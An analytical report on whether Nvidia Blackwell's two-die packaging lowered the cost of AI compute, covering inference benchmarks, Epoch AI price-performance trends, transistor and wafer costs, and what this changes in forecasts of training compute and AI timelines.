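The B200 and GB200 have nearly the same two-die GPU, but the B200 comes in eight-GPU servers and the GB200 in a 72-GPU rack, so comparing them mostly isolates the effect of the rack. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) found that on DeepSeek R1, at 60 tokens per second per user, each GPU in the rack produced almost three times as many tokens as one in a server. Each rack GPU costs only 7.5 per cent more per hour, so the rack delivers about 2.7 times as many tokens per dollar with no change to the package.

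DeepSeek R1 is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its specialised parts. Operators spread those parts over many GPUs, which have to exchange data constantly. Inside the rack, each GPU can send 900 gigabytes per second to the others, while the usual network between servers carries 50 to 100.

The advantage disappears at high speeds. At 130 tokens per second, the GB200 cost slightly more than the B200, because the operator served so few users that the work fit on eight GPUs. For the newer DeepSeek V4 Pro at 200 tokens per second, SemiAnalysis' *Inference Cost per Million Tokens* lists $5.92 for the GB200 and gives figures that imply about $2.15 for the B200. In four-bit tests on another large model, SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5/5.1 · Performance per Dollar* shows the GB300 rack ahead of B200 servers at two speeds and behind at a third.

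Rack links can't explain all of Blackwell's gain over Hopper, though. In SemiAnalysis tests on DeepSeek R1, B200s in eight-GPU servers produced tokens at a ninth to a fourteenth of the H100's cost at matched speeds.

#### Number formats and software

Patel and colleagues report that Blackwell systems deliver 9.7 times as many tokens per dollar as Hopper at 40 tokens per second, and 65 times as many at 116. Part of the gain comes from four-bit arithmetic, which Hopper doesn't speed up. The GB300's largest per-GPU gain over the H100 was 100-fold with four-bit numbers and 65-fold with eight-bit ones.

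Software can matter even more. In one four-bit test of DeepSeek R1, multi-token prediction cut the cost per million tokens from $0.251 to $0.057, a factor of 4.4, on the same hardware. With this technique, a model generates several candidate tokens at once and then checks them together.

The date of the software can change a comparison considerably, as it does for Rubin, which has two compute dies like Blackwell. In *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72*, Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026) combine early results from the cloud company CoreWeave with their own cost estimates of $3.57 an hour for Rubin and $1.84 for the GB200. They had not independently verified CoreWeave's figures. At 200 tokens per second on DeepSeek R1, Rubin is five times cheaper per token than a GB200 running 2025 software, but three times cheaper than one running July 2026 software.

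Training has the same problem. Patel and Nishball found that software updates alone raised the H100's 16-bit throughput in training GPT-3 by 57 per cent during 2024. A GB200 costs about 1.6 times as much to own as an H100, so it has to be at least 1.6 times as fast to be worth buying. DataCrunch's *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72 for AI Training and Inference* repeats a claim that the GB200 trains up to four times as fast as the H100. Its peak compute is only 2.5 times the H100's in the same number format, so any gain beyond that has to come from links, memory, software or a different format.

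#### AMD's results

Comparisons with AMD's MI355X vary even more. Signal65's *AMD Instinct MI355X vs NVIDIA HGX B200* (2026) reports that AMD's chip produced 2.15 times as many tokens per dollar as the B200 on GPT-OSS-120B, 2.11 times as many on Qwen3-Next-80B and 1.42 times as many on Kimi-K2.6. The B200 was faster on Kimi-K2.6, so AMD's advantage there comes entirely from its lower price. The report uses July 2026 rental prices of $4.71 an hour for the MI355X and $7.80 for the B200, and an AMD-focused cloud company hosted the AMD tests. With SemiAnalysis' hourly ownership costs of $1.50 and $1.73 instead of rental prices, the ratios fall to 1.50, 1.46 and 0.99.

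Signal65 reached a very different result with a different workload. Its *From Dense to Mixture of Experts* found that a GB200 rack could produce DeepSeek R1 tokens for as little as a fifteenth of the MI355X's cost, because eight-GPU systems from both companies ran into communication limits. On the smaller MiniMax M2.5, SemiAnalysis' *MiniMax M2.5/M2.7 · Performance per Dollar* shows the GB300 rack delivering only 1.1 to 1.5 times the MI355X's performance per dollar with four-bit numbers.

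AMD's *The Many Aspects of Inference Performance* (2026) objects that Nvidia's claim of a 35-fold lower cost per token compares four-bit Blackwell, with multi-token prediction, against eight-bit Hopper. AMD competes with Nvidia, but the formats do differ. Patel and colleagues found AMD competitive with the B200 in eight-bit tests on similar software, but well behind when operators combined four-bit numbers with the other methods that leading AI companies use. They blame AMD's software, though improvements to it had nearly doubled the MI355X's throughput on DeepSeek R1 in less than two months.

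#### The missing comparison

To measure what the larger package contributes, someone would have to compare a rack of 72 two-die Blackwells with a rack of 144 single-die Blackwells, using the same memory, number format and software. None of these benchmarks includes the single-die rack.

The single-die rack would have slower links between the dies that now share a package. Nvidia's link inside the package carries 10 terabytes per second. If that counts both directions, it is five to six times as fast as a GPU's connection to the rest of the rack. The slowdown from losing this link would depend on how often the two dies exchange data and how well software could divide the work between them.

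## How much of the fall in compute prices comes from packaging

No benchmark isolates the effect of Blackwell's second die, but market prices are another place to look for it. Buyers got more compute per dollar as chips with several dies took over the market, which would be expected if packaging makes compute cheaper, but a lot else changed at the same time.

### Two records of price-performance

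Epoch AI first studied 470 GPU models released between 2006 and 2021. Their operations per second per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, a growth rate of about 33 per cent a year. For 26 models that machine-learning researchers commonly used, the doubling time was 2.07 years, or 40 per cent a year.

A newer series from Epoch AI covers the AI chips sold in each quarter from 2023 to 2025. Adjusted for inflation, their price-performance grew by 49 per cent a year, doubling every 1.7 years. The two studies measure different things, so the faster growth in the newer one does not necessarily mean that improvement accelerated.

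The first study counts each GPU model once, regardless of sales, and many of the models were for video games. The second study weights 24 AI chips by how much buyers spent on them. A new chip therefore doesn't affect the second study's average until companies buy it, and that average can rise because buyers switch to better-value chips that already existed. The first study has a milder version of this problem. Epoch AI suspects that the machine-learning GPUs improved faster partly because researchers moved to better models over time.

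The studies also count operations differently. The first counts 32-bit operations, while the second uses Epoch AI's bit-weighted score, which also reflects the specialised low-precision circuits that AI chips have gained. An older analysis cited by Epoch AI found a doubling time of 1.8 years when it counted one of the faster kinds of 16-bit operation, but it had only nine data points.

Even without these differences, the acceleration would be uncertain, because the confidence intervals of the two estimates mostly overlap. The newer series has a 90 per cent interval of 36 to 66 per cent a year, and the older study's estimate for machine-learning GPUs has a 95 per cent interval of about 25 to 57 per cent.

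The older study does show that compute can get much cheaper without multi-die packaging. Nearly all of its GPUs had a single processor die, yet their price-performance rose by a third every year for 15 years.

### The jump when Blackwell arrived

Growth in the newer series came unevenly. Price-performance rose by only 6 per cent a year until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled every year. Epoch AI's quarterly figures show how closely the rise followed Blackwell's share of spending:

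| Quarter | Blackwell's share of spending | Average price-performance (H100 at its 2025 price = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 Q1 | 0% | 0.92 |
| 2024 Q3 | 0% | 1.03 |
| 2024 Q4 | 20% | 1.29 |
| 2025 Q1 | 47% | 1.60 |
| 2025 Q2 | 60% | 1.96 |
| 2025 Q3 | 72% | 2.27 |
| 2025 Q4 | 79% | 2.32 |

Blackwell was the first Nvidia data-centre GPU with two processor dies, but the second die is only one possible reason compute prices fell. Blackwell also brought new number formats, more memory and a lower markup per unit of compute, and buyers changed which other chips they bought.

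Epoch AI's figures are detailed enough to separate some of these changes. The average rose 2.25-fold between the third quarter of 2024 and the last quarter of 2025. This was partly because US export restrictions had by then ended sales of the H20, a slowed-down Hopper chip that Nvidia made for China. The H20 scored only 0.31 and accounted for more than a tenth of spending in late 2024. Leaving it out of the starting quarter raises that quarter's average by 8 per cent.

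The GB300's faster four-bit arithmetic contributed more. Counting only its eight-bit operations lowers its score from 2.33 to 1.55 and the final average from 2.32 to 1.91.

Chips from Google, Amazon, AMD and other companies also became better value. Their average score rose from 1.95 to 3.11, while their combined share of spending rose only from 19 to 20 per cent. If their average score had stayed at 1.95, the final average would have been another 12 per cent lower.

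| Change between late 2024 and late 2025 | Effect on average price-performance |
|---|---|
| The H20 leaves the market | × 1.08 |
| Faster four-bit arithmetic in the GB300 | × 1.22 |
| Better value from companies other than Nvidia | × 1.14 |
| Lower price per eight-bit operation on Nvidia's other chips and the GB300 | × 1.50 |
| Total | × 2.25 |

Nvidia's second die could have contributed only to the last factor. (Some other companies' chips also have several dies, but they use new processes and designs too.) However, the estimated production cost per operation rose slightly from the H100 to the B200, so the gain in that factor came from Nvidia's smaller markup.

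#### Could the second die have lowered the markup?

Packaging could also lower prices more indirectly. If the second die let Nvidia supply much more compute from the same factories, the extra supply might have forced the markup down.

Packaging capacity was the scarce resource when Blackwell launched, and adding a second die did little to increase the computing power obtained from each packaging wafer. A wafer holds about 27 H100 packages, which together perform about 53,000 trillion eight-bit operations per second. Epoch AI uses a price of $17,000 for a wafer of CoWoS-L, the version of packaging that Blackwell needs. At that price, the packaging cost of $1,300 to $1,600 implied by the B200's size corresponds to 11 to 13 packages per wafer, or 50,000 to 59,000 trillion operations per second. That is about the same as for the H100, before counting Blackwell's higher rate of packaging failures.

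TSMC built more packaging lines, which raised its CoWoS capacity from about 39,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to 66,000 a month at the end of 2025. The four largest US chip designers had been using nearly all of that capacity, but by the last quarter of 2025 they used 84 per cent. Ordinary chip production never constrained them as much, since they used only about a tenth of TSMC's most advanced wafers in 2025.

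#### The generation before

The previous generation change seems to support the case for packaging. At the end of 2023, the H100 was only 26 per cent better value than the A100, and both chips have one processor die. A year later, the two-die GB200 was 91 per cent better value than the H100.

*DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024) lists the H100 as 3.2 times as fast as the A100 at eight bits, but value rose by only 26 per cent because the price rose about 2.5-fold. Nvidia raised the price by less than half for the GB200. The two generations differ so much in value mainly because Nvidia kept most of the benefit of the H100's improvement for itself and passed on more of the GB200's to buyers.

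### From the P100 to the GB300

A comparison over a longer period is less affected by these price swings. Epoch AI calculates that the GB300 has roughly 200 times the performance of the P100, Nvidia's 2016 data-centre GPU. It costs about 5.5 times as much in 2025 dollars, so it delivers about 37 times the performance per dollar. That is an improvement of 49 per cent a year over nine years, the same as the rate since 2023. Blackwell's jump may therefore be largely a return to the longer trend after two years in which Nvidia charged high prices for Hopper.

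The GB300's two dies cover about 1,600 square millimetres. If the P100's die measures 610, the usual figure, the GB300 has 2.6 times as much processor silicon. Dividing both performance and price by silicon area gives:

gain in value = gain in performance per mm² ÷ increase in price per mm²

Performance per square millimetre rose about 76-fold and price per square millimetre about 2.1-fold, so value rose about 36-fold (the difference from 37 is due to rounding). Area cancels out, so a second die improves value only if it lowers the price per square millimetre or raises performance per square millimetre. The peak figures used here cannot capture gains from spending less time waiting for data.

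#### Nvidia's own breakdown

Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, has broken down the company's gains since the K20X, a GPU from 2012. *Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally, 2023) covers the gains up to the H100, and a year later he extended the comparison to the B200.

| Source of the gain | K20X to H100 | K20X to B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower number formats | 16 | 32 |
| More complex instructions | 12.5 | 12.5 |
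| Manufacturing process | 2.5 | 3 |
| Skipping zeros | 2 | 2 |
| Die size | not listed | 2 |
| Product | 1,000 | 4,800 |

Number formats matter so much because a multiplier's area shrinks faster than the number of bits it handles. On the 45-nanometre process that Dally uses as an example, a 32-bit floating-point multiplier takes up 7,700 square micrometres and a 16-bit one 1,640, so halving the number of bits lets a designer fit 4.7 times as many multipliers into the same area.

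"More complex instructions" are single commands that each trigger a whole block of matrix arithmetic. When an instruction does only one 16-bit multiplication and addition, a GPU uses about 20 times as much energy to fetch and decode the instruction and its data as to do the arithmetic. With a matrix instruction, that overhead falls to 22 per cent of the energy used for arithmetic.

Die size appears only in the second list, because Nvidia's single dies were already close to the reticle limit. On Dally's figures, peak performance per chip rises 4.8-fold from the H100 to the B200, with a factor of 2 from the four-bit format, 2 from the second die and 1.2 from the process. The second die was a big part of that generation's gain, but the 4,800-fold gain since 2012 is a little more than 12 doublings, and the second die supplied one of them.

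The B200 also uses about four times as much power as the K20X, since Dally gives a 5,000-fold gain in performance but a 1,250-fold gain in performance per watt. Some of the improvement per chip therefore comes from using more electricity, which raises the cost of running the chip.

#### Applying the breakdown to the P100

Epoch AI's 200-fold gain can be roughly divided into Dally's categories. Enlarging a single die from 610 to 800 square millimetres accounts for a factor of 1.3, and adding a second die accounts for a factor of 2.

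The contribution of number formats is harder to measure, because Epoch AI's score already corrects for the number of bits. Dally credits the move from 32 to 8 bits with a 16-fold gain and the move from 8 to 4 with another 2-fold. If the two halvings from 32 to 8 bits contributed equally, going from the P100's 16 bits to Blackwell's 4 gave an 8-fold gain. The score removes a factor of 4, which leaves a factor of 2. The extra four-bit circuits in the GB300 add another factor of 1.5.

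| Source of the gain from the P100 to the GB300 | Factor |
|---|---|
| Larger single die | 1.3 |
| Second die | 2 |
| Number formats, after correcting for bits | 2 |
| Extra four-bit circuits in the GB300 | 1.5 |
| Manufacturing process and other circuit design | about 25 |
| Total | about 200 |

The factor of 25 is whatever remains, but it can be checked against Dally's process and instruction factors, which multiply to 37.5 from the K20X to the B200. The P100 was 5.4 times as fast as the K20X. If a factor of 4 came from using 16-bit numbers, process and design had contributed about 1.35 by then. Dividing 37.5 by 1.35 leaves 28 for the years after the P100, which is close enough to 25 given how rough these figures are.

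Dally's small factor for the manufacturing process is easier to dispute, because matrix circuits need transistors and newer processes supplied them. One could move a large part of the instruction gain into the process row without changing the total or the factor of 2 for the second die. *Heeding Huang's Law* (Merritt, 2023), an Nvidia blog post about Dally's 2023 talk, contrasts the present with a time when engineers could rely on ever smaller and faster chips.

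That factor sets an upper limit on how much the second die improved peak compute per dollar. A 37-fold gain is about 5.2 doublings. If the second die had been free, it would have accounted for one of them, or about 8 per cent a year over nine years. But it was far from free, and based on the B200's estimated production costs, it added about nothing to peak compute per dollar and may have reduced it.

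### Whether transistors still get cheaper

For decades, the main alternative to adding silicon was to wait for a process that made each transistor smaller and cheaper. Adding a second die doubles the number of transistors at the same price per transistor, so waiting saves money only if new processes still make transistors cheaper.

Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make* traces the claim that transistors stopped getting cheaper to a 2014 analysis by Zvi Or-Bach, the head of a chip technology company. Milind Shah of Google later reached a similar result, finding that each new process used to cut the cost of a transistor by about 30%, but that this stopped at the 28-nanometre process, which TSMC put into mass production in 2012.

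PC Gamer's *Google says per-transistor chip costs stopped getting cheaper 10 years ago* objects that consumer prices don't fit this claim. Intel's Core i9 14900K has about 25 billion transistors and costs about $550. A comparable processor from ten years earlier had a little over two billion and cost just under $600. Transistor counts in Nvidia's graphics chips also rose about tenfold, but their prices did not rise tenfold.

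Retail prices are weak evidence, however, because they include the seller's margin. If the newer Intel die cost the full $550 to make and each transistor cost the same in both dies, the older die would have cost about $44. Intel could have sold a $44 die for $600, so constant transistor costs are possible, though hard to reconcile with a healthy profit on the newer chip.

Wafer prices provide a better test. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's wafer pricing now $18,000 for a 3nm wafer* reports figures for Apple's phone processors from the analyst Ben Bajarin. Between the 28-nanometre A7 and the 3-nanometre A18 Pro, silicon rose from $0.07 to $0.25 per square millimetre, while the transistor count rose from 1 billion to 20 billion. Apple kept its dies between 80 and 125 square millimetres. At 100 square millimetres, a billion transistors would have cost $7 on the old process and $1.25 on the new one.

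This calculation leaves out defects and uses unofficial prices. But even with the least favourable combination of die sizes, the newer transistors are 3.6 times cheaper, which is hard to reconcile with transistors having stopped getting cheaper after 28 nanometres.

#### Large AI dies

The trend looks much worse on recent processes. The largest recent density gains in Apple's chips were 86 per cent at 10 nanometres and 69 per cent at 7. Progress has slowed since, largely because on-chip memory has almost stopped shrinking.

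*Foundry Economics in the AI Age* (Bajarin, 2026) models the cost of large AI dies, including the silicon lost to defects. Bajarin estimates that a billion transistors cost about $5.40 at 5 nanometres and will cost about $11 on A16, TSMC's 1.6-nanometre process. Costs were roughly flat through the 3-nanometre generation and rise at 2 nanometres. His model is proprietary, and he is more confident in the direction than in the exact figures.

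HWCooling's *TSMC's 1.6nm chips will be unprecedentedly expensive* reports estimates of $18,000 to $20,000 for a 3-nanometre wafer, about $30,000 for a 2-nanometre wafer and up to $45,000 for an A16 wafer. At the same yield, a 2-nanometre wafer would need at least 50 per cent more transistors than a $20,000 3-nanometre wafer to keep the cost per transistor from rising.

If Bajarin assumes similar wafer prices, his figures imply that a wafer of large A16 dies holds only about a quarter more working transistors than a 5-nanometre wafer but costs 2.6 times as much.

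The dispute is partly about which years and die sizes are compared. Transistors in small chips got much cheaper after 2012, mostly in the earlier years. For the large dies in AI chips, the cost per transistor seems to have stopped falling by the 3-nanometre generation and is probably rising on the newest processes.

#### TSMC's margin

The price Nvidia pays for a transistor also differs from TSMC's cost of making it. Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%* puts TSMC's gross margin at 66.4 per cent in the third quarter of 2026. The company had revenue of $46.7 billion and shipped 4.476 million wafers, according to Hardwareluxx's *Quartalszahlen bei TSMC* (2026). That is about $10,400 of revenue and $3,500 of production cost per wafer, averaged over old and new processes.

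Newer factories do cost more. Bajarin estimates that capacity for 50,000 wafers a month costs $16 billion at 5 nanometres and $28 billion to $30 billion at 2 nanometres and A16. Spread over five years of full production, that is about $5,300 per wafer at 5 nanometres and $9,700 at the newer nodes. The $4,400 difference is only about a third of the rise in wafer price from $17,500 to $30,000. Higher running costs must account for some of the rest, but part of it is probably profit margin. A strong competitor could therefore lower the price of transistors without any new technology.

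### What this means for an AI chip

Processor dies make up only $900 of the B200's $6,400 production cost, so the price of transistors has a limited effect on the total. A denser process can lower the cost of compute even if each transistor costs more, because it fits more compute into the same package.

Suppose that a new process doubled the number of transistors in each of the B200's dies, and that peak compute doubled with it. The package stays the same size, and packaging yield stays at 79 per cent:

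| Cost of each transistor | Memory | Production cost | Change in cost per operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | $7,500 | down 41% |
| Doubled | Unchanged | $9,800 | down 23% |
| Unchanged | Doubled | $11,200 | down 12% |
| Doubled | Doubled | $13,500 | up 5% |

Doubling the compute by adding dies, with twice the memory and packaging, at best leaves the cost per operation unchanged. The denser process has a lower cost per operation in three of the four cases. Its cost is higher only when transistors cost twice as much and the chip needs memory in proportion to its compute. A real process offers much less than a doubling of density in one generation, so the saving is smaller and takes longer to arrive.

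Adding dies may not even keep the price per transistor constant. Reuters' *TSMC to raise chipmaking prices by up to 10 percent in 2027* cites a Nikkei Asia story that TSMC plans to raise its base prices by 5 to 10 per cent from 2027. TechSpot's *Wafer prices may climb up to 20% next year* (2026) reports that the research firm TrendForce expects increases of 5 to 20 per cent across contract manufacturers. Packaging prices could rise more than advanced wafer prices. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* relays a report of a rise of up to 20 per cent, which TSMC has not confirmed. It adds that Blackwell reportedly takes three to four times as long to test as Hopper, and that Rubin could take up to seven times as long.

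A 10 per cent rise in wafer prices would add about $90 to the production cost of a B200, and a 20 per cent rise in packaging prices would add $220. Together, these increases would raise that cost by about 5 per cent without adding any transistors.

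## What the answer changes in forecasts of AI compute

Forecasts of AI progress usually estimate how much computation a company will be able to use to train a model. How packaging affects that estimate depends on whether the forecaster starts from a budget or from a supply of silicon.

### Spending or silicon

One method starts with a budget:

training compute = spending on the training run × compute per dollar

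The other starts with the factories:

training compute = operations per second per mm² × mm² of AI chips produced × share used in the training run × length of the run

The dollar method and the area method describe the same chips, so their forecasts should agree. In the dollar method, a second die changes the forecast only if it changes the price of compute. The area method already includes the second die in the total silicon produced, so joining two dies raises the forecast only if the fast link between them lets each square millimetre do more useful work.

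Some analyses count chips instead. Epoch AI's *Training compute decomposition* attributes about 40 per cent of past growth in training compute among the top ten models to the quantity of hardware, and 48 per cent among the top five. Two-die chips would change such a split even if nothing else changed, because a company that buys the same silicon in half as many packages seems to have fewer but better chips.

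Forecasts also need to account for the share of chips used in a training run, which can't grow forever. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year, while training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year. Chip sales alone can't explain the faster growth in training compute, so companies must also be giving a larger share of their chips to each run, training for longer or using the chips more efficiently, all of which have limits.

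### Counting the same silicon twice

Suppose a factory makes 1,000 dies a month, each with one unit of compute. It can sell them as 1,000 one-die chips or 500 two-die chips, and either way the total is 1,000 units. A forecaster who multiplies the doubled compute per chip by the forecast supply of 1,000 dies gets 2,000 units, because this counts the second die in each chip twice, once as a better chip and once as more silicon.

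Dean (2025) corrects for die area in *Compute Forecast*, which supports the AI 2027 scenario of rapid AI progress. He projected that Nvidia's leading chip would go from 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second on the H100 to 6,000 trillion on Rubin, a sixfold gain in three years. But he also expected Rubin to have 2.4 times the die area, so the gain per unit of area would be 2.5-fold, or about 1.35-fold a year.

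Dean expected the area of AI chips produced to grow 1.65-fold a year, or 4.5-fold over three years. Multiplying that by the corrected gain gives 11 times as much new compute, compared with 27 times using the uncorrected sixfold gain. A ten-year forecast that extended the uncorrected trend would be about 18 times too high, because it would assume that Nvidia keeps adding die area at the same rate and that the added area uses none of the wafer supply.

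Dean also cites Epoch AI's historical trend of 1.35-fold growth a year to support his figure. That trend appears to measure 32-bit performance per GPU rather than per unit of area, so the two numbers may match partly by chance. The distinction mattered less when nearly every GPU had one die, but a per-GPU trend that includes Blackwell is no longer a good measure of improvement in the silicon itself.

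Dividing performance by the number of compute dies is only a partial fix. Rubin moves some input and output circuits to separate small dies, which leaves more room for arithmetic on the large ones. As a result, performance per compute die rises faster than performance per square millimetre of all the silicon in the package. A forecast based on area has to include the small dies too.

### Growth after 2028

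Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* (2025) uses the dollar method. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 A100s, and Nesov expected its site in Abilene, Texas, to have 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips in 2026. That would be about 160 times the computing power in four years, or growth of 3.55 times a year.

Most of that growth comes from spending. A training system with 100,000 H100s cost $4 billion to $5 billion, and Nesov put the Abilene system at $22 billion to $28 billion, so costs rose about 2.35-fold a year. At that pace a system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which he considers barely plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which he doesn't expect anyone to pay unless AI has become far more capable.

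Compute per dollar grows much more slowly. Nesov estimates that 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second cost $45,000 with H100s and $22,000 with GB200 racks, including everything around the chips. That is a gain of about 1.4-fold a year over two years, in line with the longer trend. He counts the full price of each two-die package, so he doesn't count the second die twice.

If spending stops rising, growth in training compute falls from 3.55-fold to 1.4-fold a year. Training systems would have grown about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, and the next 2,000-fold increase would take 22 years.

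#### The reply from the supply side

A reader responded with the area method, using figures that match Dean's. Compute per unit of area would grow 1.35-fold a year, chip production 1.65-fold and the share of chips in the largest training run 1.5-fold, for a total of about 3.4-fold. That is close to Nesov's 3.55, so the two methods give similar growth rates for the years before the slowdown.

The reader expected production to keep growing 1.3-fold a year and compute per unit of area 1.2-fold, for combined growth of 1.56-fold, compared with Nesov's 1.4-fold. Even if production grew only 1.2-fold a year, Nesov's figure would require growth in compute per unit of area to slow to 1.16-fold, and the reader thought 1.16-fold was too low.

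The reader suspected that the difference came from profit margins, which Nesov's method seemed to hold fixed, though sellers would probably have to cut prices once spending stopped growing. Nesov replied that even if sellers gave up all the margin they could, the cost of a training system would fall by at most 60 per cent. That one-time saving would take 2.8 years off the 22.5-year wait for the next 2,000-fold increase.

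He did change his mind about spending. The largest projects of the dot-com boom around 2000 cost $19 billion to $26 billion in 2025 dollars, and 25 years later the biggest technology companies could each invest about $80 billion a year, three to four times as much. He applied a similar increase to the $140 billion projects of the late 2020s, assumed a company could put two years of investment into one system, and arrived at $840 billion for a single system by 2050. With that spending, the second 2,000-fold increase would come around 2045 instead of 2050.

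The dollar-based and silicon-based calculations then both gave compute growth of about 1.55-fold a year between 2028 and 2045. The first multiplies 1.1-fold growth in spending by 1.4-fold growth in compute per dollar. The second multiplies 1.3-fold growth in silicon production by 1.2-fold growth in compute per unit of area.

The totals match, but the growth rates behind them are hard to reconcile. Compute per dollar can grow 1.4-fold a year while compute per unit of area grows 1.2-fold only if the price of each square millimetre, including everything around the chip, falls by 14 per cent a year, or 14-fold over 17 years. Giving up margins would lower the price by a factor of 2.5 at most, and Nesov himself doubts that silicon will get cheaper per unit of area. If the price per square millimetre stays constant, spending has to grow 1.3-fold a year to reach the same total, which would turn a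 $140 billion system in 2028 into a $12 trillion one in 2045.

#### Whether packaging is a one-time gain

Larger packages could lower the price per square millimetre by saving on the equipment around the chips. Nesov expects this to help, but mostly before 2030. The effect is also too small to fill the gap, since doubling compute per package saved at most 23 per cent, a factor of 1.3, in the H100 example.

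Nesov is reluctant to remove packaging from the long-run trend on these grounds, though. Much of Moore's law, the long trend towards cheaper computation, probably came from one-time gains. Different people notice different gains and call those exceptional. A forecast that subtracts packaging because it will run out, but doesn't add whatever comes next, will be too low.

This is a good argument against cutting the trend mechanically, but a weaker reason to expect the trend to continue, because someone still has to find and pay for the next gain. Another participant pointed out that chip companies fund research out of sales, so if spending on chips levelled off, hardware progress might nearly stop. Nesov answered that the 1.4-fold figure was a starting point to adjust from and that he wasn't confident it would hold.

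Packaging and lower margins might also make compute per dollar grow faster than the trend for a time. If it grew 1.5-fold a year instead of 1.4-fold, it would take ten years to reach twice the trend level.

### How much the growth rate matters

How much a change in hardware progress matters depends on how spending changes. The table shows how many years it takes for training compute to grow 1,000-fold. The first column of results assumes 2.54-fold growth in spending, which combined with 1.4-fold growth in compute per dollar gives Nesov's 3.55-fold growth in training compute.

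| Yearly growth in compute per dollar | Spending grows 2.54-fold a year | Spending grows 1.1-fold a year | Spending stays flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 5.2 years | 13.8 years | 17.0 years |
| 1.4-fold | 5.5 years | 16.0 years | 20.5 years |
| 1.3-fold | 5.8 years | 19.3 years | 26.3 years |
| 1.2-fold | 6.2 years | 24.9 years | 37.9 years |

Each entry is the number of years compute takes to grow 1,000-fold, calculated as ln(1,000) ÷ ln(s × p), where s is the yearly growth factor for spending and p is the one for compute per dollar. Lowering p from 1.4 to 1.2 adds only nine months when spending is rising fast, but more than 17 years when spending is flat.

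The nine months make the first case look easier than it is. Starting from a $25 billion system in 2026, 1,000 times the compute would cost about $4 trillion if p is 1.4 and $8 trillion if p is 1.2. Companies would run out of money long before either date, so a realistic forecast starts in the first column and moves to the right.

The 1.3-fold row is the most relevant to packaging. It shows a 1.4-fold trend after removing the 8 per cent a year that Blackwell's second die could have added if it had been free. The second die's actual contribution was probably close to zero, so nothing needs to be removed from the trend. A fall to 1.2-fold would require some other slowdown, such as transistors no longer getting cheaper.

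A single gain also has a limited effect on forecast dates. The 23 per cent saving would bring 1,000-fold growth forward by about nine months if spending were flat and p were 1.4, and by less than three months if spending kept rising. Even doubling compute per dollar would bring it forward by only two years in the first case and by less than seven months in the second.

### What published models count

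For decades, forecasters have used compute to predict when powerful AI will arrive. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" estimated how much computation it would take to train a system comparable to a human brain, and when someone could afford it. According to Epoch AI's *Projecting compute trends*, she split the affordable amount into the cost of compute, spending and algorithmic progress. This is the dollar method with software added. Her median date for AI as important as the Industrial Revolution was 2050.

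*Projecting compute trends* replaced her compute estimate with a direct extrapolation from developers' past compute use. This avoids double counting because it multiplies nothing together, but it can't show what would happen if packaging stopped helping or spending levelled off. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model* again started from dollars spent, with separate settings for investment, hardware price-performance, algorithmic progress and the amount of compute required.

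In *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, hardware efficiency rises with research spending up to a limit the user can set, and expanding computing capacity quickly is costly. Someone who thinks packaging was the last cheap improvement could set a lower limit, while someone who agrees with Nesov about one-time gains would set a higher one.

Dean's AI 2027 forecast starts with chip area and derives dollar figures from there. He expected the world's stock of AI compute to grow 2.25-fold a year, reaching the equivalent of 100 million H100s by the end of 2027. The leading company's share would grow 1.5-fold a year, so its compute would grow 3.4-fold a year.

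His cost figures fit the view that packaging has not made silicon cheaper. The total cost of ownership for one H100's worth of compute falls from $50,000 in 2023 to $15,000 in 2027, while compute per unit of area rises from 0.66 to 2.4 times the H100's level. Multiplying the two gives the cost of an H100-sized piece of silicon and everything around it, which stays between about $30,000 and $36,000 in every year of the forecast. The fall in the cost of compute therefore comes entirely from more compute per square millimetre.

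#### From compute to timelines

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), an update from the team behind AI 2027, takes the leading project's compute over time as an input rather than calculating it from chips, dollars or area. Packaging can therefore affect the model's forecast dates only if someone changes that input.

In the new model, a "superhuman coder", an AI that is faster and better than a company's best programmers, arrives at the end of 2031, five years later than in one version of the AI 2027 model. Slower growth in compute and in the number of human researchers accounts for only about one of those years, and a weaker assumed effect of AI on AI research accounts for about two. In most of the model's runs, more than half of the progress towards general AI comes from software, which limits how much a change in hardware costs can matter. The model also leaves out AI's possible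 effect on chip design and manufacturing, though one of its developers allows for this by making his own forecast of later progress somewhat faster.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gives hardware a much larger role. It studies the time horizon of AI systems, which is the length of task they can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long a person would need. In its model, algorithmic progress depends on investment in compute, so halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

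As a rough calculation, suppose that time horizons double every four months, a recent pace that the AI Futures team mentions, while compute grows 3.55-fold a year. Under the proportional rule, if spending kept rising, lowering annual growth in compute per dollar from 1.4-fold to 1.2-fold would stretch the doubling time to about four and a half months. With flat spending, the doubling time would be 15 months at 1.4-fold and 28 months at 1.2-fold. The rule doesn't allow for AI speeding up software research enough to make up for scarce compute. The AI Futures model does, so someone who accepts that model has much less reason to worry about the price of chips.

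The effect could also take a while to show. One reader of Nesov's post guessed that if compute growth slowed sharply by 2029, AI progress wouldn't become obviously slower until 2031 or 2032, because companies take time to learn how to use the hardware they already have.

### Packaging as a limit on supply

Packaging has affected the number of AI chips more clearly than their cost. Epoch AI collects estimates of the year-end capacity of TSMC's CoWoS lines, measured in wafers per month. The 2026 figures are projections.

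| End of year | CoWoS wafers per month | Growth at the midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | 2.6-fold |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | 1.9-fold |
| 2026 | 90,000–110,000 | 1.4-fold |

Dean had expected packaging and HBM capacity to double each year, but he lowered his estimate to about 1.65-fold annual growth because newer packages and taller memory stacks are harder to make. In his forecast, advanced packaging therefore lowers the number of chips the world can produce.

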